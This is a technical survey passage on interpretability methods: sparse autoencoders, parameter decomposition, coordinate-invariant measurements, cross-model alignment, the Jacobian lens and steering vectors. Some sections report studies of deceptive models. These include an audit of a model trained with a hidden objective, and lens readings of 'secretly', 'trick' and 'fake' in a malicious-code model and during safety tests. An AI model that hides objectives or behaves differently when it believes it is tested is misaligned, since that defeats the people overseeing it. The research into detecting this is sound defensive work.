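SAEs can be useful without recovering a model's true features. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature let them steer the model, whether or not another SAE would have found exactly the same direction.

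Imperfect agreement between runs may be tolerable. Suppose two runs find directions for the same concept with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Moving an activation by 1 along one direction moves it by 0.8 along the other and by 0.6 perpendicular to it. Moving along either will probably change the intended behaviour, but the side effects may differ. An engineer can measure those effects and choose the better direction without deciding which one is real.

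SAEs have also helped find problems that researchers didn't know to look for. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and its training data, and SAE features were among the tools they used. The exercise was a realistic test of whether incomplete methods can help an investigation. It doesn't show how much SAEs contributed, because searching the training data also helped.

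The defence works better for steering and exploration than for ruling out a danger. Researchers can test what a deception feature does once they find it, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model lacks it. Rare features are the least stable across runs, and dangerous behaviour may be rare in the text used to train the SAE. Peng and colleagues' theory suggests training the SAE on text where the relevant behaviour is common, but this requires researchers to know what kind of behaviour they are looking for.

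## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

An SAE learns its directions from a model's activations, which reflect the input text as well as the model. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) argues that explaining each layer's activations in isolation will probably produce features of the activations, which may differ from the features the model computes with. Some researchers have therefore tried to split up the weights instead, since the weights determine the whole computation.

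### Structure that the model doesn't use

Suppose the pairs of numbers a model receives in training always lie on a complicated curve, but the model processes the two numbers independently. Its activations will lie on a curve too, and an SAE may learn a feature for each section of that curve, even though the model doesn't use the curve. The readable features that Heap and colleagues found in transformers with random weights are an extreme case of this.

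A model may also combine features differently from an SAE. Suppose the model's activations represent a blue square, a red square, a blue circle or a red circle, and later layers read colour and shape separately. As in the earlier base64 example, the sparsity penalty favours the combined features, because "blue square" is one active feature and "blue" plus "square" is two. The activations don't show which description the later layers use.

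In another of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples, ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². The next matrix reads only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, but the activations also vary along others. One commenter pointed out that gradients would reveal the right direction, because they contain information about what later layers do.

Several readers thought these examples did not justify the title. They argued that steering can show whether a model uses a feature, and that it is useful to know that a model represents red squares even if it handles colour and shape separately. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that their argument isn't decisive, but reply that anyone who needs later layers to choose between features has conceded that one layer's activations are not enough. Their reply seems right if the aim is to find the model's own coordinates.

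Another reader objected that weights have no meaning without data, because the same weights could be safe in one application and dangerous in another. The methods developed since then do use data, but only to find out which weights matter on which inputs.

### Splitting a matrix into pieces

*Parameter decomposition* writes a model's weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. The simplest component of a weight matrix is a *rank-one* matrix, which measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, usually in infinitely many ways.

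The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is a simple example. For any two perpendicular directions, it is the sum of two pieces, each of which copies the part of the input along one of those directions. The matrix alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one pair of directions over another.

Now suppose every input lies on one of two fixed axes, so it has the form (a, 0) or (0, b). If the pieces lie along those axes, the second piece outputs zero on the input (2, 0), and removing it changes nothing. If they lie along the diagonals, the same input produces (1, 1) from one piece and (1, −1) from the other. These add up to (2, 0), so removing either piece gives the wrong answer. Only the split along the fixed axes lets us remove a piece without changing the output.

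*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three properties that components should have. They should add up to the original weights, the model should use as few components as possible on each input, and each component should be simple, involving few matrices and few directions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) distinguishes its method from ordinary matrix factorisations by noting that these can have the first property without the other two.

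### From gradients to random ablations

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based decomposition in January 2025. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters. It then adds up the k most important components and runs the model with only those weights. Training adjusts the components until this reduced model gives the same output as the original.

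Each component was as large as the whole model, so a thousand components would take a thousand times the memory. Gradients can also be misleading. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to its query have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing the query might change the output.

In June 2025, *stochastic* decomposition replaced the large components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, and the gradients with a second network that learns to predict each piece's *causal importance* on each input, from 0 to 1. Every training step multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. One loss penalises differences between the altered model's output and the original's, and another penalises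 high importance. Together they train the second network to assign high importance to as few pieces as possible while still including those whose removal would change the output.

Removing all the unimportant pieces together would be simpler, but it would be a weaker test. In the earlier example of a pruned circuit, one node added 3 to the score of "when" and another subtracted 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removed them together could mark both as unimportant. Random ablation will often weaken one more than the other, which changes the score.

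If every other component were always switched off completely, even a lookup table would pass. One could invent a separate component for each training text that produces the right output on that text, without examining the model, and the match would be perfect. Switching the other components partly on exposes the problem, because they interfere and make the output wrong.

The same rule can prevent the mistake with coloured shapes. Suppose each object's activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and we want a piece of the weight matrix that matters only for blue circles. Its output would have to be zero for blue squares, red circles and red squares. But a blue circle's activation equals a blue square's plus a red circle's minus a red square's, and the piece is linear, so its output would be zero for blue circles too. An SAE can have a feature for blue circles alone because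 its encoder is nonlinear.

### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

Random ablations were enough for many toy models but caused problems in language models, because small effects tend to cancel. Suppose 10,000 unimportant pieces each change a token's score by 0.01, half of them upward and half downward. Multiplying each by a random fraction typically changes the total by about 0.3, whereas removing all the downward ones changes it by 50.

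Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, therefore added an adversary in *Interpreting language model parameters* (2026). It uses gradients to search for the fractions that harm the output most, and training penalises the resulting error. When they trained without it, an adversary could later find ablations that made the predictions worse than random guessing. They also kept the random ablations, mainly because these stop training from stalling early.

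When the researchers test a decomposition, the adversary must choose one ablation for a whole batch of texts, like the adversary proposed earlier for pruned circuits. This restriction prevents it from exploiting random interference in each text. During training, the adversary carries its choices over from one batch to the next and adjusts them three times per batch, which requires less computation.

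The Goodfire researchers also added a penalty on how often each piece is important, because a rank-one piece can still combine unrelated circuits. Suppose a matrix adds two numbers, and every input again has the form (a, 0) or (0, b). A single piece could read both numbers, or two pieces could read one each. Either way, each input needs one piece, so the penalty on importance is the same. The new penalty grows slightly faster than a piece's frequency. For 1,000 inputs divided equally between the axes, it is about 9.97 per input with a single piece and 8.97 with two, so training favours using two pieces.

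Whatever the pieces fail to reproduce goes into a leftover matrix, which training keeps small and always treats as unimportant.

### Models with known answers

Researchers first tested parameter decomposition on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including some with features in superposition. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, the matrix that writes them has three inputs and two outputs, so a singular value decomposition can divide it into at most two pieces. Parameter decomposition can use three, one for each feature. When only the first feature is active, the pieces for the other two receive zero input and can be removed without changing the output.

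According to the Goodfire researchers, these methods can find known mechanisms in superposition, multidimensional mechanisms, and mechanisms that don't coincide with particular neurons, heads or layers. Researchers also used stochastic decomposition to find induction heads in a transformer trained on an artificial induction task, and applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

These tests show that the losses can lead to the correct decomposition when there is one. Toy networks have cleanly separated mechanisms because their designers chose tasks with separate parts. Nobody knows whether a language model's mechanisms separate as cleanly, and there is no known answer to check its decomposition against.

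### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The Goodfire researchers decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on general text. They split all 24 matrices in its attention blocks and MLPs, about 28 million parameters in total, but not the token embeddings. The decomposition started training with 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 were important at each token.

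The table gives the model's loss under different ablations. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover matrix | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
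| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row matters most for an explanation that mentions only the important pieces. Without the other pieces, the model loses as much performance as it gained in the last 88% of its training, so together they still contribute to performance. The paper compares such figures with the 10% that OpenAI reported for an SAE at one layer of GPT-4, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the two models differ so much in size.

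Adversarial ablations do far more damage. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful ablation and 3.8 after 80 steps. After 160 steps it reached 25, more than twice the maximum of 10.8 that could result from giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability. Adversarial training therefore makes harmful ablations harder to find but does not eliminate them.

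A comparison with transcoders gives better evidence that the pieces describe the model's own computation. When transcoders replace all the MLPs, each can receive either the original model's activations or activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. Some transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by only about 0.2 nats when they received those activations, but by about 3 nats when errors could accumulate. The decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in either condition. It did worse than the best transcoders did in the condition they were trained for, but it seems to depend less on how it was trained.

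The pieces were also about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. They measured this by asking a language model to pick out the one text in a group that didn't activate a given piece.

Parameter decomposition may add most in the study of attention, because it splits the query and key matrices as well, while attribution graphs based on transcoders usually hold the attention patterns fixed. In layer 1, one query piece is important on 97% of tokens and one key piece on nearly 100%. Together they make several heads attend to recent tokens, so someone studying one head at a time would see only part of the mechanism. Removing the query piece greatly reduces the attention to recent tokens.

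Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and interacts with a key piece that responds to "it". The pair helps the model recognise phrases such as "it is unlikely", but also causes errors, because a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Following one prediction

For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers first looked for a small set of pieces that could make this prediction without the others. They found six, and with only these the probability rose to 0.895. Four carry information about the princess's gender to the next token, and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

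This explanation is incomplete. The circuit gives "her" a probability of 0.969 under random ablation, but less than 0.0005 when an adversary chooses how much of each other piece to keep. Repeating the search with random and adversarial ablations produced a circuit of 150 pieces, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under adversarial ablation. The other pieces seem partly to suppress competing predictions. The faithfulness failures in pruned sparse models therefore occur here too, and a faithful circuit for a single pronoun is much larger than a readable one.

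The six-piece circuit is still informative, since removing its attention output piece from the full model changed the top prediction to "his". For the same sentence about a prince, the corresponding pieces responded to both men and women, though more often to men. Given the princess sentence, the prince circuit predicted "his". The researchers suggest that the model may default to the male pronoun, although the evidence comes from a heavily reduced model.

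They also tried to edit the model by hand. One piece in layer 2 is active on punctuation that begins an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the direction it writes to promote the letter "o", which turns emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, but fine-tuning a small add-on to the same matrix with 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects near emoticons but more in other text. The researchers say they chose this task because a few pieces were dedicated to it, so the experiment shows that such edits are possible but not that they usually work.

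### Does the method find coordinates or choose them?

In principle, the pieces give a set of coordinates for the weights that doesn't depend on the residual stream's arbitrary axes. If the stream is rotated, the pieces' directions rotate with it.

They do depend on the data. The identity matrix treats every direction alike, so the axes in that example came from the inputs. If the inputs had lain on the diagonals, the method would have split the same matrix along them. Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection therefore still partly applies to this method, which Bushnaq helped develop. But the method excludes many irrelevant patterns, such as separate features for sections of a curve, because a linear piece can't respond to one section and output zero on all the others.

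The answer also depends on the measure of simplicity. Whether a matrix that adds two numbers contains one mechanism or two is partly a matter of definition, and the penalty on frequency leads to a count of two. The Goodfire researchers say they lack a general measure of how simple a computation is and are not confident that their penalties are the best ones.

Rank-one pieces may be too small for some mechanisms. In the modular addition network, the sine and cosine of a frequency form a plane, and most inputs use both dimensions. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane would work equally well as pieces, so only the whole plane can reasonably be considered part of the model. The researchers can merge pieces that are often important together, but the result depends on a setting that they did not tune carefully. With 10,000 pieces, setting it to 6.6 would merge two equally frequent pieces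 if they occurred together more than half the time, while setting it to 60 would merge them only if they did so more than 90% of the time.

If the method found a unique set of coordinates, separate training runs should produce the same directions. The researchers matched each direction from one run with the most similar direction from another and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What the runs learned | Average similarity |
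|---|---|
| Directions that pieces write | 0.48 |
| Directions that pieces read | 0.52 |
| Whole pieces | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained to match each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained to match the model's output | 0.44 |

These similarities are well above chance, since the best match among a thousand random directions in 768 dimensions would be about 0.12. But they are too low to show that the method has found the model's only natural parts. Some of the disagreement could come from planes like the one in modular addition, where runs can find the same mechanism but divide it differently.

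Transcoders also become inconsistent across runs when they are trained on the output, so this training seems to explain much of the difference between the methods. Ordinary transcoders have to reproduce the activations, which gives every run the same detailed target, so the agreement between runs could come partly from patterns in the data that the model doesn't use.

The decomposition is more stable in the number of pieces it uses. The researchers trained versions with half, twice and four times as many available pieces, and the number in use stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that it doesn't keep splitting features as an SAE does. They also report that 2.7% of directions in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for transcoders of different sizes. That comparison is less convincing because a match required a similarity above 0.5, and if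 the versions agree no better than separate runs do, many directions would have no match.

### What larger models would require

The importance values take a lot of computation to produce. The network that predicts them takes the inputs to all 24 matrices and outputs a value for each of the 38,912 pieces. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The decomposition trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the original model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. Running the ablated model repeatedly adds to that.

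Larger models would probably need a larger importance network, and deeper ones may need more adversarial steps. If the penalty on importance is too high, the decomposition stops reproducing the model, and if it is too low, too many pieces are active at once. The researchers usually have to adjust this penalty and two learning rates for each new model. Better engineering could reduce the computation and tuning required. Unlike weight-sparse training, the method doesn't require training a new language model.

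It is less clear how much resistance to adversarial ablation a decomposition needs. If the test requires too little, explanations of separate inputs may not combine into an explanation of the whole model, but if it requires too much, it would reject good decompositions because of harmless interference. The researchers suggest requiring resistance to the ablations people are likely to perform. That may be enough for editing a model, but an investigator looking for hidden behaviour can't easily list the relevant ablations beforehand.

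Decomposing a model only on texts about a particular subject, or decomposing only the change in weights caused by fine-tuning, would take less computation. But the pieces depend partly on the choice of texts, so a decomposition based on ordinary requests might leave a rarely used mechanism in the leftover matrix or combine it with something else.

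## Measurements that do not depend on the choice of coordinates

Parameter decomposition finds different pieces in different training runs, much as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find different features. A more cautious approach is to measure only quantities that are the same in every coordinate system, without looking for the right one. How many quantities qualify depends on which changes of coordinates one allows.

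### What survives a change of coordinates

A network is a chain of functions that each turn one layer's state into the next layer's. We can describe any of these states in new coordinates if we can convert back to the old ones and we adjust the functions on either side to match. The strictest version of the approach allows every smooth, reversible change of coordinates, including changes to curved coordinates such as polar ones, and treats a property as meaningful only if none of these changes alters it.

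Very few properties of a layer are independent of the choice of coordinates. Near a particular input, a matrix called the *Jacobian* approximates how small changes in the layer's input affect its output. By changing the coordinates of the layer's input and output, we can turn this matrix into any other with the same shape and rank. The rank is the number of independent quantities that pass through the layer. For example, a layer might receive 512 numbers and produce 512 others, but depend on its input through only 22 combinations. No change of coordinates can alter that number. Coordinate changes also preserve topology over larger regions, such as whether the inputs that produce a certain output form one loop or two.

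The number 22 is well defined, but it measures only how much information passes through the layer, not what that information is. Sparsity would be more helpful, but it depends on the choice of coordinates. With this much freedom in that choice, one can always find coordinates in which every layer's function is sparse, so we would learn nothing about the model by finding them.

Most of these changes also produce a model that is no longer a transformer. The residual stream of a dense transformer can only be rotated, and rotations preserve much more. Take a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Stretching each output axis separately can turn it into the identity matrix, which removes the 3. Rotations leave its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, at 3 and 1. Rotating a set of activation vectors preserves the table of all their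 dot products and no further information, because any two sets with the same table differ only by a rotation or reflection.

Some quantities also stay the same when the space is stretched. If a later layer reads the residual vector h along a direction w, the result is w·h. Any invertible linear change to h has a matching change to w that leaves this number the same. Researchers can therefore get coordinate-free measurements by pairing something that writes to a space with something that reads from it.

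### Reading attention heads from their weights

Two products of an attention head's weight matrices do not depend on the head's internal coordinates. W_QᵀW_K determines where the head attends if the model does not use rotary encoding, and W_OW_V determines what the head copies. Rotating the residual stream changes both products, but their singular values stay the same and their singular directions rotate with the stream.

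Rotary position encoding puts a rotation R(Δ) between the query and key matrices, where Δ is the distance between two tokens. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses this to measure how strongly a head can respond to position. The measure, ρ, is the average of

‖W_Qᵀ(R(Δ) − I)W_K‖² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖²

over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the longest text the model accepts, where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose a head has only two coordinates and its query and key matrices are both the identity. At a distance where the encoding has turned these coordinates by 10 degrees, the ratio is about 0.03, and where it has turned them by 90 degrees, the ratio is 2. A head with a low ρ gives nearly the same score to a pair of tokens at any of these distances.

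Induction heads should have a low ρ, because the earlier occurrence they match can be at any distance. Bento tested this in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and found rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74 between ρ and a standard measure of induction. The ten strongest induction heads were all among the 7% of heads with the lowest ρ in TinyLlama, and among the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B.

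This result is impressive for a number calculated without running the model. But a low ρ isn't enough to make a head an induction head, and Bento stresses that ρ measures a head's capacity to use position, not whether it does. Researchers also knew about induction heads from watching models process text. Without that knowledge, a low ρ would show only that a head is insensitive to distance.

Even ρ can change when the model's function stays the same. Adding the same constant to all the scores for a given query has no effect after the softmax, but it can change ρ, as Bento acknowledges. ρ also depends on whether one first multiplies RMSNorm's gains into the query and key matrices.

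In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split each matrix in the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small into its singular directions. They then train a mask to keep as few directions as possible while reproducing the model's predictions on a task. One task uses sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", which should end with "Jerry". With about 9% of the directions, the reduced model was 70% accurate, compared with 79% for the full model. On a task about comparing numbers, the reduced model kept about 5% of the directions but matched the full model's answer only 33% of the time.

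They then examined one attention head known to matter for the sentence task. Its seventh singular direction averages 3.5 on names and −4.4 on action words such as "went" and "gave". Its 28th direction responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. Its first direction responds to the first token of any text, 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later tokens. Treating the head as a single unit would hide these differences.

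However, ranking directions by singular value, an invariant measure computed from the weights alone, was a poor guide to their importance. The trained masks reproduced the model much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values. But training a mask brings back the problem that Drori found in pruned circuits, where the search can select combinations that work only after the other parts are removed.

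Singular directions are also perpendicular to each other, while features in superposition are not. Suppose a head matches French text with French text and questions with questions, and the stream represents these two features by unit vectors 60 degrees apart. W_QᵀW_K is then a sum of two terms, one for each feature. Its singular directions are the sum and the difference of the feature vectors, with singular values of 1.5 and 0.5. Analysts would find these directions whatever coordinates they used, but each direction mixes the two features. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions are meaningful.

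### Aligning separately trained models

Another approach is to measure the rotation between different models' coordinates. In the earlier example, one model stores "French" and "question" as a and b, while another stores them as (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. If we run both models on the same texts, we can find the 45-degree rotation that brings their activations closest together. Finding the best rotation is called the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*, and a single singular value decomposition solves it exactly.

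*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) applied this to several copies of a 104,000-parameter transformer trained on bracket matching, and to nine copies of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model. The copies of each model differ in random seed. McCann trained an SAE on one copy and used it to reconstruct the activations of another, with and without the rotation. An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average activation.

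| Pythia-70m, range across layers | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of each feature's activity in the two copies | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The high explained variance is only weak evidence that one dictionary works for both copies. In a control on the bracket model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, almost as high as the rotated activations (0.98 to 0.99). An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well when their mean and covariance are right, even if they carry no information about the text. The correlations are a better test because they compare each feature's activity on the same tokens. They show that the rotation clearly helps, but in most layers more than half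 of the features still behave very differently in the other copy.

McCann also reports that the rotation between two copies was no closer to a reordering of the axes than a random rotation would be. If training with Adam gave every copy the same kind of meaningful axes, the rotation should be close to a reordering. This is further evidence against a readable basis in the residual stream, but it is not decisive, because noise largely determines the fitted rotation in directions where the activations hardly vary.

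Another of the paper's findings is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy, the closest matches between their dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in most layers, before any rotation. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should reduce the best match among about 4,000 directions to around 0.16. McCann explains the result by saying that the decoders align while the encoders don't, but both parts of an SAE work in the same space. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and changed little during training, in which case their similarity would not be evidence about the models.

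According to the abstract, the rotation transfers steering vectors too, but the steering experiments used only unrotated vectors. In Pythia, these vectors changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the copy they came from. This shows that an unrotated vector can disrupt another model's predictions, but not that a rotated one would have the intended effect there.

A rotation also doesn't make the copies' weights match. In the bracket models, the best rotation and reordering McCann found still left a difference between two copies' weights of more than 260 times the threshold set in advance. The effects of removing corresponding components had correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69. So the copies seem to hold much of the same information but compute it in different ways. All these results come from small models, and McCann names models with more than 10 billion parameters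 as the main open test. That test would need little computation because the fit uses a single batch of text.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a theoretical reason to expect a simple map between the final states of two models. If the models give every input the same scores, then Λh = Λ′h′, where Λ and Λ′ are their output matrices and h and h′ are their final states. As long as the columns of Λ′ are linearly independent, we can solve for h′ as a linear function of h. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, and two training runs never give exactly the same scores, although Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version.

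Lee and Kondor use independence from coordinates to decide which *probes*, small classifiers trained on activations, suit models whose coordinates are arbitrary. A probe that multiplies two coordinates, x₁x₂, becomes (x₁² − x₂²)/2 after a 45-degree rotation, so a rule that allows only one product of coordinates would accept the probe in the original model and reject it in the rotated one. A rule that allows any product of two linear functions avoids this problem, because rotation turns each such product into another. Lee and Kondor prove that if a family of probes has a limited number of parameters, is closed under addition and scaling, and doesn't depend on the choice of linear coordinates or origin, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. The simplest useful case is degree one, which gives ordinary linear probes.

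They also transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labelled examples for Mistral, though labels were still needed for Qwen. Alignment can save a lot of work once researchers understand one model, but rotating a direction from that model into a second one won't help if nobody knows what the direction means in the first. The bridges between dense and weight-sparse models are also a form of alignment, and they are useful because the sparse model is already readable.

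### Using the vocabulary as a reference

Every language model has one set of coordinates with known meanings, the tokens at its output. The final matrix W_U has one direction in the residual stream for each token, so we can describe a final-layer activation by the tokens whose scores it raises. The *logit lens* also applies W_U to earlier layers, but this assumes that a direction means the same thing at every depth.

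Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear readouts force a model to represent properties in consistent directions. If the model reads a property from a hidden state h as w·h, where w is the readout's weight vector, only the part of h along w affects the result, whatever the context. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 but replaced its linear output with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20%, so the model could solve the task without making its answers linearly readable. Some runs developed linearly readable answers anyway. The theorem assumes that a linear readout can recover the property, so it is narrower than the paper's title suggests and doesn't apply to information that only a later MLP can extract.

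To connect earlier layers to the vocabulary, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*. They calculate how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. They average the resulting matrices over positions and 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens gives

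softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

which ranks all the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly h disposes the model to produce them, now or later. If we rotate the residual stream by R, then h becomes Rh, J becomes RJRᵀ and W_U becomes W_URᵀ. The rotations cancel, so the ranking doesn't depend on the stream's axes.

The average is meant to pick out *verbalizable* representations, those the model could put into words in many contexts. If a direction raises the score of "yes" by 3 in half of all texts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its average effect is zero, so "yes" does not appear in the lens. If a direction raises the score of "France" by 1 in every text, "France" does appear, even where the model isn't about to write it.

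Each token has a lens vector, a row of W_UJ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so an activation can be written as a combination of lens vectors in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of activations that are sums of a few lens vectors with positive coefficients. An SAE describes activations in the same way, except that each lens vector is already labeled with a token. The researchers have to choose how many vectors count as "a few", and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

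In one example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". It only counted, but as it did so the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". Neither "halfway" nor "done" was in the prompt or the answer. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

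These interventions are more convincing than the word lists, because a linear map to the vocabulary will always rank some words highest. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but had trouble with more complex reasoning. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access, but take no position on whether language models have experiences.

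The lens takes its labels from the vocabulary, so it can label only what the model might say. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and the output of roughly the first third of the layers is largely unreadable. The basic method covers only single-token concepts, though the researchers describe extensions to phrases. So the lens can reveal an intermediate conclusion, but much of the computation that produced it remains unlabeled.

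### What a readout can measure

The matrix J is less well defined than the ranking of words. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, points out that a network can be rebuilt with its residual stream multiplied by a different positive constant at each layer and still compute the same function. An ordinary transformer would need extra constants on its residual connections for this, much like SliceGPT's extra matrices. If the stream at one layer doubles and the final layer stays the same, that layer's J halves. Ranking layers by the size of J would therefore give different orders for two networks that compute the same function.

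This objection does not apply to the lens's word rankings. Halving J and doubling h leaves Jh unchanged, and if the final layer changes scale too, the normalisation removes the difference. Mazaheri therefore takes all measurements after the normalisation.

Two measurements that do not depend on the model's coordinates can still disagree if they summarise a ranking differently. In experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri gave the model passages in different languages and measured how highly the lens ranked the name of the language. On a percentile scale, moving from 25th place to first in a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens changes the score by only 0.0001. A logarithmic scale gives much more weight to the top places. The two scales put the peak about 15 layers apart.

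The language's name ranked higher when the task required knowing the language than when the model only had to check for a question mark. But a single linear probe could identify the language from the activations in both cases, so the lens doesn't show all the information in the activations. Mazaheri found that attention brings the information into a readable form at the end of the prompt, mainly in the middle layers.

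To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, Mazaheri replaced parts of its state at layer 39 with values from a passage in another language. Replacing the whole residual vector, the attention output or the output of one head changed the lens ranking by nearly the same amount, but the effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4. A large change in the lens ranking is therefore poor evidence of a large change in behaviour. The lens directions do affect the model's answer, however. Removing only the lens direction for the new language after replacing the whole residual vector prevented 19% to 46% of the answers that the replacement had caused, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

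### Many vectors can steer the same behaviour

Steering seems to offer a way to test a direction without choosing axes, by adding it to a layer's activations and measuring the change in output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that such tests can't single out one direction, even in a model whose coordinates are fixed. For small changes, adding a vector v changes the output scores by Jv, where J is now the Jacobian from the chosen layer to the scores. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n, then v and v + n have the same effect. For example, if later layers use only the first of two coordinates, (1, 0) and (1, 5) are equally good steering vectors, though they are 79 degrees apart.

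The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the text. The average difference in trait scores was about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also compared steering vectors found by two methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar effects.

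These experiments support a weaker conclusion than the theory. The perpendicular vectors changed the output scores, in several cases by about as much as steering itself did, so they were not in the null space of J. The researchers estimated the size of that null space from how the activations vary, which is a different property, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the connection. A vocabulary has more entries than the residual stream has dimensions, so J could have no exact null space. If two vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions had similar effects, perhaps neither changed the sentiment much. In another experiment, adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

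The tests show that a trait score is too coarse to identify a direction. Measuring every output score on many texts would rule out most of the alternative directions, and one could then choose the shortest vector with the desired effect. Rotations preserve length, so this choice wouldn't depend on the stream's axes. The Jacobian lens already does something similar, because its vectors have no component that the averaged Jacobian maps to zero.

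But the shortest vector may not be the one the model uses. In the two-coordinate example, suppose formal and informal texts produce activations that differ by (1, 5). The earlier layers write (1, 5), while the later layers read (1, 0), which is the shortest steering vector. Neither description depends on the choice of axes. Which vector counts as "the direction for formality" depends on which part of the computation a researcher wants to explain.

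## Theories that explain behaviour without naming features

Two research programmes try to learn about a model without choosing directions to represent its features. Researchers use *singular learning theory* to measure how far a model's weights can vary before its loss rises. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tries to calculate from the weights how often a model will behave in a particular way. Neither calculation requires knowing what any direction means.

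### The learning coefficient

Suppose training has found weights w* with a low loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight space in which the loss is less than ε above its value at w*. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses the exponent λ as a measure of complexity. A model with a low λ is simpler in the sense that many nearby weights work almost as well.

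For example, with two weights, the loss w₁² + w₂² is below ε inside a circle of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero whenever either weight is zero. Its low-loss region is a cross along the two axes, with an area that shrinks like ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller divides the circle's area by 10,000 but the cross's area by only about 10. The loss w₁²w₂² has λ = 1/2, and the area of its low-loss region also has a logarithmic factor.

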